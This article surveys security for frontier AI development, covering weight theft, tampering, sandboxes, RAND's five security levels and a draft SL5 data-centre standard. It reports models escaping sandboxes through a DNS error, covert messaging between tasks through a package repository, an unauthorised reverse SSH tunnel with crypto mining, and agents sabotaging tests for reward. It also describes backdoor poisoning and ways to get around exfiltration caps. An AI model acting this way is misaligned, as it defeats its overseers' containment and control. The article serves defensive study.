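# Security requirements for frontier AI developers during training, testing and deployment

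## What needs protecting before a model is released

Security requirements for frontier AI developers are the technical standards, company policies and laws that set how these companies protect their models and limit what the models can access. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Risk management in the field has mostly focused on the decision to release a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers usually evaluate a model's risks and use the results to decide whether to put it on the market, although companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

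By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, the model has existed for weeks or months. During that time, people can steal or damage it, and it can cause damage itself because current models run code and use tools. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that capabilities have advanced faster than several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge during development itself.

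### From pretraining to release

A model's development begins with pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text, code and other data, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the data better. The weights make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips that perform many simple arithmetic operations at once. A large run links thousands of them through a fast internal network. The accelerators and the storage, software, sites and staff access around them form the training infrastructure.

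Hardware fails during long runs, so the training program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals and can restart from the last one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of how well common security standards fit training sites, points out that a checkpoint used for recovery is also a portable copy of the model. Early checkpoints are worth little to a thief, but later ones are worth more, and the number of copies in storage grows as training goes on.

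Before release, the developer already has to protect checkpoints, training data, the training code and the methods it contains, and the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that give people and programs access to the rest. Researchers, engineers and data centre staff can access these assets, as can anyone who controls the management plane, the tools that start jobs, update firmware and operate servers remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation treats the management plane as a special danger because a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster.

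During pretraining, a model only predicts data and cannot act on the systems that train it, but earlier models working as coding agents can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on how much of the company's research coding agents do, gives their success rate without human help as 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. An agent that launches a run needs access to the cluster, so an earlier model may hold working credentials for the machines that train its successor.

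The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, often with tools and code, and the training program adjusts it according to a score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from RL training, describes a typical task in which the model has to repair a real bug in real software. The model issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each, until it submits its repair and a set of tests decides the reward. All this happens in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should limit what the code or model inside it can reach. This sandbox has no network connection, which keeps the model from looking up answers or causing harm elsewhere. The developer still needs to filter commands, according to *What Broke & Why*, because an unrestricted agent will try dangerous ones and may "win" by sabotaging the tests.

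Many tasks need some network access. A programming task, for example, may need to download software packages. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the usual compromise, as used in the sandbox system of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each task gets its own list of permitted destinations, which might include one public package library but not another, and a filter rejects all other traffic. Further rules stop the model from reading leftover answers in log files or forging requests through internal channels. DeepSeek's engineers write that these controls offer no general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering bugs in the operating system's kernel. Agents can also use a permitted destination for a purpose that nobody intended. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents used a software package repository to pass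 messages between separate tasks. A list of permitted destinations would not have flagged this, since the repository was on it.

RL also requires the developer to guard practice environments, scoring programs and answer keys, which change all the time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) relayed a post on X in which an OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers build, alter and test such environments. Any of them can leave a security gap by mistake.

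Developers evaluate checkpoints during RL as well as after it. Evaluation can also give more people access to the model. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, access to model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data as each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The model being tested may also be less restrained than the released version. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended.

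The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff or systems use a model for real work, before or without public release. The model moves from practice problems to the company's actual code and messages. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, summarising OpenAI's account, reports that staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Internal use is heavy, with the median OpenAI researcher using $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

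Finally, release gives customers access to the model. If the company hosts the model, customers send it requests but never hold the weights, and the company still needs to protect those weights and all the old checkpoints. If the company publishes the weights, there is no reason to steal them, though its training methods may remain secret. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups all these steps into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

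### Four ways harm can occur before release

The most familiar threat is theft of the weights and methods. The Foundation for American Innovation assesses that the likely thieves include capable nation-states and sophisticated insiders. For example, an engineer with access to checkpoint storage could copy last week's checkpoint to a server abroad. Training would continue and the original would stay in place, but whoever received the copy could run the model or train it further, including to remove its refusals. Such unauthorised copying out of a protected system is called exfiltration. It may be hard to notice, and the Foundation warns that monitoring techniques from ordinary corporate networks may not work at the data rates of a training cluster.

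Tampering changes the model while leaving it in the developer's possession. An attacker might, hypothetically, plant documents in the training data that pair a rare phrase with subtly insecure code. The finished model would write code normally until the phrase appeared. Or the attacker might alter a stored checkpoint and wait for a hardware failure to make training restart from it, so that everything the model learned afterwards would build on the altered copy. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints. Tampering also concerns governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) cites the US Bureau of Industry and Security's point that government can hardly rely on a model unless it can determine that the model withstands attempts to disable or manipulate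 it.

A third kind of harm comes from the model itself. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access by exploiting an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how the model then reached an outside company's chatbot. More serious cases that summer, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, had involved models being tested.

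This can be called accidental deployment, because a model acts on people or systems outside its training or test environment though nobody decided to deploy it there. To the owner of an affected system, the model is in use, but its evaluation is unfinished, its safeguards may be absent, and the people affected do not know it exists. Business Standard reports that in July the models ran without their usual guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay in the sandbox.

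*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a similar concept, the control incident, in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or on human oversight. Control incidents and accidental deployments overlap, but either can happen without the other. A model that disables a monitor inside the company causes a control incident but reaches no one outside. If testers mistype an address and point a hacking exercise at a real firm, the result is an accidental deployment even if the model follows its instructions exactly.

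The fourth source of harm, internal use, differs from the others because someone decided to allow it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model built to work on one problem for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access. Earlier models stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists another danger, misuse by company insiders without outside oversight, and criticizes how little policymakers and the public see of what happens.

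### Why a check at release comes too late

The argument for security rules during training is that some harms can occur before a release check. The check can stop a company from offering a dangerous model to the public, but it cannot recover a stolen checkpoint, undo an intrusion into someone else's server, or prevent harm from internal use that may already have gone on for months.

A release check might in principle detect tampering, but testers would have to find the input that triggers the altered behavior, and an attacker will choose one that ordinary tests are unlikely to contain. If they do find it, the developer must work out when the tampering happened and retrain from a checkpoint saved before then, which requires knowing which checkpoints are clean. Controlling who can write to the data and checkpoint stores, and recording every change, costs much less than investigating and retraining,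 but these controls must be in place during training.

Companies accepted part of this reasoning before the incidents of 2026. According to Belfield, sixteen of them committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 went further. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards, and at the highest, "Critical", it requires protection during development whether or not the company plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier RL run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI calls this an aspiration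 and doubts that such cases can soon match those of aviation or nuclear power.

Many rules apply when a company "deploys" a system, which could include using a model internally before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the term could cover more than public or commercial release. Regulators have not necessarily adopted this reading.

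There are real objections to requiring security before release, mainly the cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new controls, and estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it covers. Rules for training also have to apply before anyone has measured the finished model, so the developer must predict what it will be able to do. Belfield concedes that surprises happen even with the best effort. Strict rules for every run would burden many harmless ones. These problems are a good reason to tie the rules to capability and test repeatedly during the run, but not to wait until release.

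### Two directions of protection

Some of these rules keep outsiders from the model, and others keep the model from outside systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* draws the line by the role of the AI system: in a cybersecurity incident it is the target, in a control incident it is the source. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar cut between attacks that target AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

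Developers need to both prevent theft of a model and contain the model itself, and a measure that does one well can be useless for the other. Vetting staff and encrypting stored checkpoints hinder a thief but don't stop a model that has permission to run code from escaping its sandbox. Even if the sandbox is sealed, an engineer with the right credentials can still steal the weights. Older security tools, including RAND's five security levels and the trusted execution environments that shield data from a machine's own operator, were developed mainly to counter human attackers.

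Threats from outsiders and threats from the model itself overlap in several ways. A model could copy its own weights to an outside machine, which would be both theft and escape, and the three US agencies single out weight copying as a channel of particular concern. An outward connection can also let people in. ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a link that starts inside a network and lets an outside machine reach back through it. It also diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that neither action was authorised for its task.

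An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks, helps keep attackers out and models in. Air gaps are rarer than press reports about models "without internet" suggest. When OpenAI moved its frontier training offline in October 2026, it gave the models a stored copy of web pages instead of live sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This separates the models from the internet but does not air-gap the cluster. Business Standard reports that after the Hugging Face break-in the company had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its own test agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services.

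A true air gap would be more burdensome. According to InfoCom's summary of his remarks, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and he doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone. Even then, staff would come and go with knowledge of the methods, and training data would have to be brought in, so insider theft and data poisoning would remain possible.

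## RAND's five security levels

Security specialists often rate a frontier developer's defences on a scale from SL1 to SL5, which the US research organisation RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defines each level by the attacker that the defences should stop, from an amateur at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. It wanted to give companies and governments a shared way to describe what a set of defences achieves. A security team's choices can be reasonable for the company and still leave the public exposed.

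The scale covers only the theft or copying of weights. RAND excluded tampering, sabotage, stolen training methods and harm that a model causes by acting on outside systems. RAND focused on weights because a thief needs little else to run the model, and because weights are easier to guard than most other assets. They can take up a terabyte or more and few people need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture.

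### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the skill, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. It did so with the help of 32 experts it interviewed, including security staff from AI companies, government specialists and two people who study insider threats. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the same classes.

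| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
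| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state resources such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so the security level a developer needs depends partly on how much a state wants its model.

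RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from cracked passwords to bribery, planted devices and armed break-ins. Some do not involve the stored files, such as distillation, in which the attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. RAND included a method if it found a real case of its use or if enough experts vouched for it.

For each route, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND assigned defences against that route to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1, then adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for the first three classes but open to states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

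### What each level requires

SL1 is ordinary good security practice. The company keeps its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, encrypts them, requires two-factor authentication and logs who accesses them.

At SL2, the company may store the weights only on servers, not laptops, and staff need a physical security key to access them. The company also tracks copies and has an outside firm try to break in. These measures should stop most hackers who send convincing emails to hundreds of companies and follow up wherever somebody clicks.

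SL3 adds protection against insiders. Even authorised staff can no longer read the weights freely and have to work through software that makes copying hard. A researcher might send the model inputs and receive outputs, or run any code they like but take data out only very slowly. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code in this way and at most 20 to copy the weights. The developer also needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

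From SL4 upwards, the developer can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The weights stay in physically separate systems, and hardware restricts how fast data can leave, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. Confidential computing should protect the weights while a chip processes them. RAND also calls for four independent layers of security and a security team of about 100 people.

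SL5 requires armed guards, eight independent security layers, and a completely isolated network for training and much of the research. For models that serve customers, RAND proposed sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. It knew of no such device, and in 2024 it considered SL5 "currently not possible". A later draft standard specifies detailed controls for SL5.

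The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 site also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. RAND intended the lists for calibration, not as a standard that an auditor could enforce. It has separately studied how sectors such as nuclear power and health care enforce their own standards.

### One bribe at SL2, SL3 and SL5

RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the employee's beliefs. For example, a foreign buyer could hide its identity when paying a researcher to copy an unreleased model. If the researcher finds the company too secretive, the recruiter might say the copy will serve transparency.

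A researcher who tried to steal a model's weights would probably succeed at SL2. RAND does not count insiders among the attackers at this level, and the whole development team may have access to the weights. The researcher could log in with their own security key and send a checkpoint to an outside server. The company should later be able to identify them from the logs, but it could not get the copy back.

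At SL3, the researcher cannot open the file directly. They could still run code on the machine that holds the weights and copy out pieces within their data allowance, which in RAND's example is 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, copying a 1-terabyte model would take more than 80 years. A compressed or partial copy might be good enough, however, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. Copying a part one-tenth the size would still take more than eight years. Openly requesting a full copy would not work either, because several people, including a senior executive, have to approve it.

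The buyer's best option at SL3 is to corrupt more people or take over their accounts. RAND's example allows 50 accounts, which together could remove 100 gigabytes in two months. RAND also suggests capping total output at less than 1% of the weights a year. The two examples are inconsistent, because 50 accounts using their full allowances would exceed that cap many times over. Limiting each account without limiting the total protects well against one bribed researcher but poorly against an attacker who controls many accounts.

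At SL5, the researcher is never alone with the system and cannot bring in a phone or memory stick, and several people review anything that leaves, so bribing one person is no longer enough. But the attacker at this level is far stronger. It could spend years placing its own people in the company, threaten a colleague's family, or tamper with equipment before the developer buys it. The eight layers are meant to ensure that other defences remain even if an employee is corrupt and a supplier is compromised at the same time.

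### Where developers stand

The clearest estimate of developers' security levels comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. A few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 measures, while others seemed much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of around 40 people, so she has better access than most outsiders. She made clear that this was her own estimate and that companies do not publish their levels. Her estimate is now more than a year old.

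Evidence from July 2026 is less specific. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the protection of training methods, think that most frontier developers might already follow many of the practices at SL1 and SL2, and that developers can likely begin on SL3 now. They relied on expert discussions rather than inspections. Their view is consistent with an industry somewhere around SL2 and SL3 but does not confirm it.

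OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 do not settle the matter either, because RAND's scale does not measure how well a sandbox contains what runs inside it. However, a human attacker might have been able to use some of the same weaknesses in supporting services.

If Thiergart's estimate still holds, most developers could probably keep out a lone professional hacker and perhaps a criminal group. By RAND's definitions, they could not reliably stop a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency.

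### Nevo's case for a national effort

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, who was first author on RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies will not close this gap on their own. He gives two main reasons for government involvement. The first is that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its models. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime. The second is that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Nevo notes that Google DeepMind planned at the time to apply only SL2 to some models that could help cause mass casualties. He also expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve them first.

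Nevo proposes a two- to three-year programme, coordinated from the White House, covering software, hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations. Government agencies would give AI companies better techniques for auditing the code they depend on, and would share some anti-tamper technology that the state has so far kept to itself. Intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy. The government would also build small pilot data centres and then full-scale SL5 sites, which it would own. Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars.

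Nevo calls the aim optionality. The country would develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to require them, so the programme itself would not slow AI development.

Nevo's first reason is convincing, because people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model. The competition argument supports a common rule at least as well as public spending, since a rule that binds every American developer puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. Government help is hardest to replace for things companies cannot buy, such as counterintelligence or realistic test attacks by state hackers.

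Optionality works less well for models that are still in training. Nevo's pilot sites would run finished models but not pretrain new ones. He suggests moving a model there in an emergency if it turns out after training to need protection, but by then its weights will have spent months at a lower level of security, and a thief may already have them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has the same limitation. Its SL5 facility design uses one-way data links and mathematically verified components, but it is only for trained models and requires limited connectivity and fixed software. Researchers could hardly train a model under those conditions, because they change their code constantly during training.

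Thiergart also doubts that the government's usual methods would suit AI companies. Security clearances take too long, many key technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would move to a remote data centre. She expects that research would become prohibitively slow if companies divided information as strictly as most US insider-threat programmes do. She would reuse what the government already has where possible and invent new arrangements where necessary.

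### How good is the evidence?

RAND relies mainly on expert judgement to decide which measures would stop which attackers. It gathered many examples of successful attacks, which show that the attack routes are real but not that the recommended defences would have worked. RAND's method did not include testing any of its five benchmark systems against live attackers.

The scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale, where some believed the SL3 measures would stop everyone and others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about output limits, which provide much of the protection against the bribed researcher at SL3. Some thought these limits were extremely useful and compatible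 with normal research, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm research.

Better evidence is hard to obtain because successful spies stay hidden. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. So the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that a developer is safe. The evidence on isolated networks, on which SL5 depends heavily, is mixed at best. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks over 15 years that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks. One expert told RAND that classified networks with automatic leak tests had about 300 unintended communications a year.

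Attackers also improve, and RAND scored what each class of attacker could do in 2024. A year later, Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If AI allows one professional to do the work of ten, a $10,000 operation starts to resemble a $1 million one, and a company that hasn't changed its security drops a level in practice. Anyone who writes these levels into a policy or law should expect to revise the measures regularly.

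Tests at individual companies can supply some of the missing evidence. At SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team to receive employee credentials and try to steal the weights. At SL4, the developer also places software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself and reach the internet. The results support a claimed level much better than a list of installed controls does, because a single forgotten checkpoint on a poorly protected server can undo all the other measures, and a team looking for a way in has a fair chance of finding it.

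### Is theft still worth preventing?

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If anyone can soon download a comparable model for free, a thief gains only a short head start, and spending billions to prevent the theft seems a poor use of money. RAND partly accepts this objection, since it sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public.

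Thiergart replies that sabotage matters even if China catches up. She expects progress to accelerate as companies hand more of their AI research to AI systems, so a developer set back at the wrong moment might never recover. Two evenly matched rivals would then have strong reasons to damage each other's models, and other capable states would have their own motives. This is a good argument for securing training infrastructure, but a weaker one for RAND's scale, which deals with theft. Strict access control and regular integrity checks help against both theft and sabotage, but a cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from corrupting a training run.

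Four months can matter because the thief has a leading model without monitoring or refusals during that time. If the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders could otherwise have used those months to repair them before attackers had an equivalent model. The thief may also gain more than four months, because the gap between released models understates the lead of a checkpoint still in training.

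These replies justify protecting the most capable models while they are ahead, but not applying SL5 to every model. The delay that security measures cause also matters. If a company protected a four-month lead with rules that slowed its own research by six months, it would be worse off, at least commercially, than if the theft had happened.

The second objection is that a competitor can steal the methods and train its own model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable methods can also be described very briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The limits on outgoing data that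 protect a terabyte of weights would not catch a paragraph of text.

Stolen weights give a working model to anyone who can afford to run it, including a group that could never train one, so a criminal group would almost certainly prefer weights to methods. Stolen methods help a thief build better models for years, but only if the thief has chips, data and skilled engineers. A well-equipped state might prefer them for that reason.

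Because weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as the foundation for five parallel levels of security for methods. They recommend dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it, with stricter divisions at each higher level. At the top two levels, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and move their work into shielded rooms. A company could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its methods if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

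## The SL5 draft standard for AI data centres

RAND's description of SL5 lists aims but lacks the detail a company would need to build a data centre. The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, has tried to supply that detail. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They want the same optionality that Nevo argues for, in which frontier developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of choosing to. About 100 technical specialists took part, including security engineers from frontier developers. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

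The draft assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker. It is designed mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a frontier model at that stage is more valuable for internal research than for serving customers, so the design has no connection for outside users. A company that also wanted to sell access to such a model would need another facility, perhaps one like the inference-only design that RAND published in August 2026.

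Besides model weights, the draft covers research methods, software, input data and outputs. It also aims to prevent tampering and keep systems running, two goals that RAND's scale leaves out. Each company sets the capability threshold at which a model becomes a "covered model" that needs SL5 protection, so two companies could both follow the standard and protect very different models.

### Why ordinary data centre standards leave gaps

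The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The standards included NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a type of audit that corporate customers often expect of their suppliers. The Foundation concluded that these standards work in ordinary data centres but were not designed for AI training.

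The main mismatch concerns network traffic. In an ordinary data centre, security teams concentrate on the boundary, where firewalls and similar devices inspect traffic entering or leaving. They also divide the internal network into segments with checks between them. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data move between accelerators inside the building, and the accelerator network has no points where a device could inspect them, so an attacker who gets past the boundary meets few further checks.

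Responding to an attack is harder too. A security team can disconnect a suspicious office computer and investigate, but isolating part of a training cluster can stop the whole run. Every hour of idle accelerators costs money, so managers have a reason to wait for better evidence while the attacker remains inside.

Buyers have less influence over their hardware than usual because so few companies make it. Except at classified sites, existing standards also rarely call for protection against emanations, the faint electromagnetic signals that a well-equipped spy can use to work out what a machine is processing. The industry has no common vocabulary for events such as checkpoint manipulation. Developers therefore either treat a training site as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls, and outsiders have no consistent way to judge the result. The Foundation recommends that, until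 a dedicated standard exists, developers protect checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems, isolate the management plane, and prepare response plans for weight theft and poisoned training data.

Two newer documents fill some of the gaps. The European standards body ETSI published a specification for AI computing platforms in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the specification calls for isolation between users of shared accelerators, recovery of training after a cyberattack, and verifiable records of how a model was developed and trained. A month later, the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had security guidance. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*,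 the threats it identifies include insiders, tampered firmware and silent data corruption. The NIST guidance is voluntary, although earlier NIST publications have become contract requirements.

NIST's draft covers computing, storage, access and management. It leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project. The SL5 draft concentrates on several of these, so the two documents mostly complement each other.

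### An overlay for measures that take years

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft standard as an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US agencies and many of their contractors already use. Many of the controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay fills some of these blanks and adds guidance for a particular setting, without changing the catalogue's text.

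A control called Heterogeneity requires diverse technologies for the components an organisation specifies. The SL5 draft specifies the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and requires at least two in series from different suppliers. An attacker who knows of a flaw in one supplier's device would still have to defeat the other.

With an overlay, a security engineer who knows the catalogue can see what SL5 adds, and a company that already follows the catalogue can keep its existing procedures. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended the same approach, and NIST used it to draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), which covers supercomputers.

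Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes. A company can tighten its password rules in a week, but it cannot quickly shield a finished building. Chip makers settle a chip's security features before they send the design to the factory, so a developer that wants particular features in 2029 has to negotiate for them years earlier. A developer that waits until the threat is obvious will have to use whatever chips are on the market.

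RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the same catalogue for companies to introduce in six to 12 months. The SL5 draft has only 43 controls, but many take far longer to introduce. A company that met all 43 would still not be at SL5, because it would also need most of the controls from existing high-security baselines. Later versions of the draft will map these from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

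The standard is still at version 0.1. A web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has the same version number and is marked as updated on 4 June. Its staff vetting rules differ from those in the March text, but its cap on outgoing data and its open questions are the same. The web edition seems to be hosted on a contributor's own computer rather than the Task Force's website, so its wording may not be final.

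### Weight Enclaves inside an isolated network

The SL5 Network is the developer's internal network for training covered models and using them in its own work. It is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. It can span several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a data centre in another state. The links between sites are encrypted, but their signals travel through places that the developer does not guard.

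Within this network, Weight Enclaves hold the covered weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) all take place there. Each enclave occupies a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Transfers that exceed an enclave's cap on outgoing data must be made on encrypted drives.

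Any program that can read the weights could also copy them, so an enclave runs only approved software. The developer tests each program and signs it cryptographically, and the accelerators reject anything without a valid signature. An attacker who controls the host machine could still run approved operations in an order that leaks data, so the developer must also prevent harmful combinations, for example by having the accelerator check the sequence.

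Experiments that models write and run take place outside the enclaves. For example, a covered model inside an enclave might write code to test a more efficient way to train small models. The code leaves the enclave as text and runs on a confined machine with limited privileges in the wider SL5 Network. The results go back to the covered model, which plans the next experiment. The code does not need a full human review before it runs because it never has access to the weights.

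This should keep much automated research fast, but experiments with the covered model itself will be slower. The draft prohibits interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher trying a new fine-tuning method cannot adjust the program while it runs. They have to write it elsewhere, wait for testing and a signature, and repeat the process if it fails.

Reinforcement learning would also be awkward. During a run, the model writes its own commands, which nobody can test and sign in advance, so the practice environments would presumably have to be outside the enclave. Every command would then have to cross the boundary, and the amount that can cross is limited.

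### A cap on outgoing data

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how many bits can leave per second, regardless of what the software on either side does. This protects against undetected theft, because even a well-hidden transfer takes time.

Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to choose a limit that suits the size of its model and the threats it expects. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists specific thresholds as unresolved. The limit affects both how long it would take to copy the weights and how much output the model can send. At 10 million bits per second (10 Mbit/s), copying one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take 800,000 seconds, about 9 days. Each running copy of the model would need 1.6 kbit/s for its output, assuming it writes 50 tokens (fragments of words) per second at about four bytes per token.

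| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte of weights (arithmetic) | Copies of the model that could send text at once (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | About 6,250 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | About 625 |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | About 60 |

Over a 1 Mbit/s connection, several hundred researchers could use the model at once, but a thief who took over the whole connection would need three months to steal the weights. By then, open-weight models might nearly have caught up.

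The cap is less suited to automated research, the draft's main use case. Text from 100,000 copies of the model working at once would need 160 Mbit/s, and a connection that fast could copy out the weights in about 14 hours (also calculated). The draft says the cap assumes that covered models are "substantially larger than required outputs" that cross the boundary. If they are not, the company needs other controls, which the draft does not specify.

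A developer can reduce the output it needs by stripping out the model's reasoning and sending only the final answers, or by summarising results inside the enclave. The covered model could also write a brief plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. A drawback of stripping out the reasoning is that any monitor that reads it for signs of misbehaviour would have to run inside the enclave.

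RAND warns that a tenth of the weights may be enough for a thief, which would cut the 93 days to about nine. RAND's suggested limit at SL3, 1% of the weights per year, is about 2.5 kbit/s for a 1-terabyte model. That is less than the text two running copies of the model produce, and a company that relies on its best model for research could hardly accept so low a limit. Even the slowest rate in the table is about 40 times higher.

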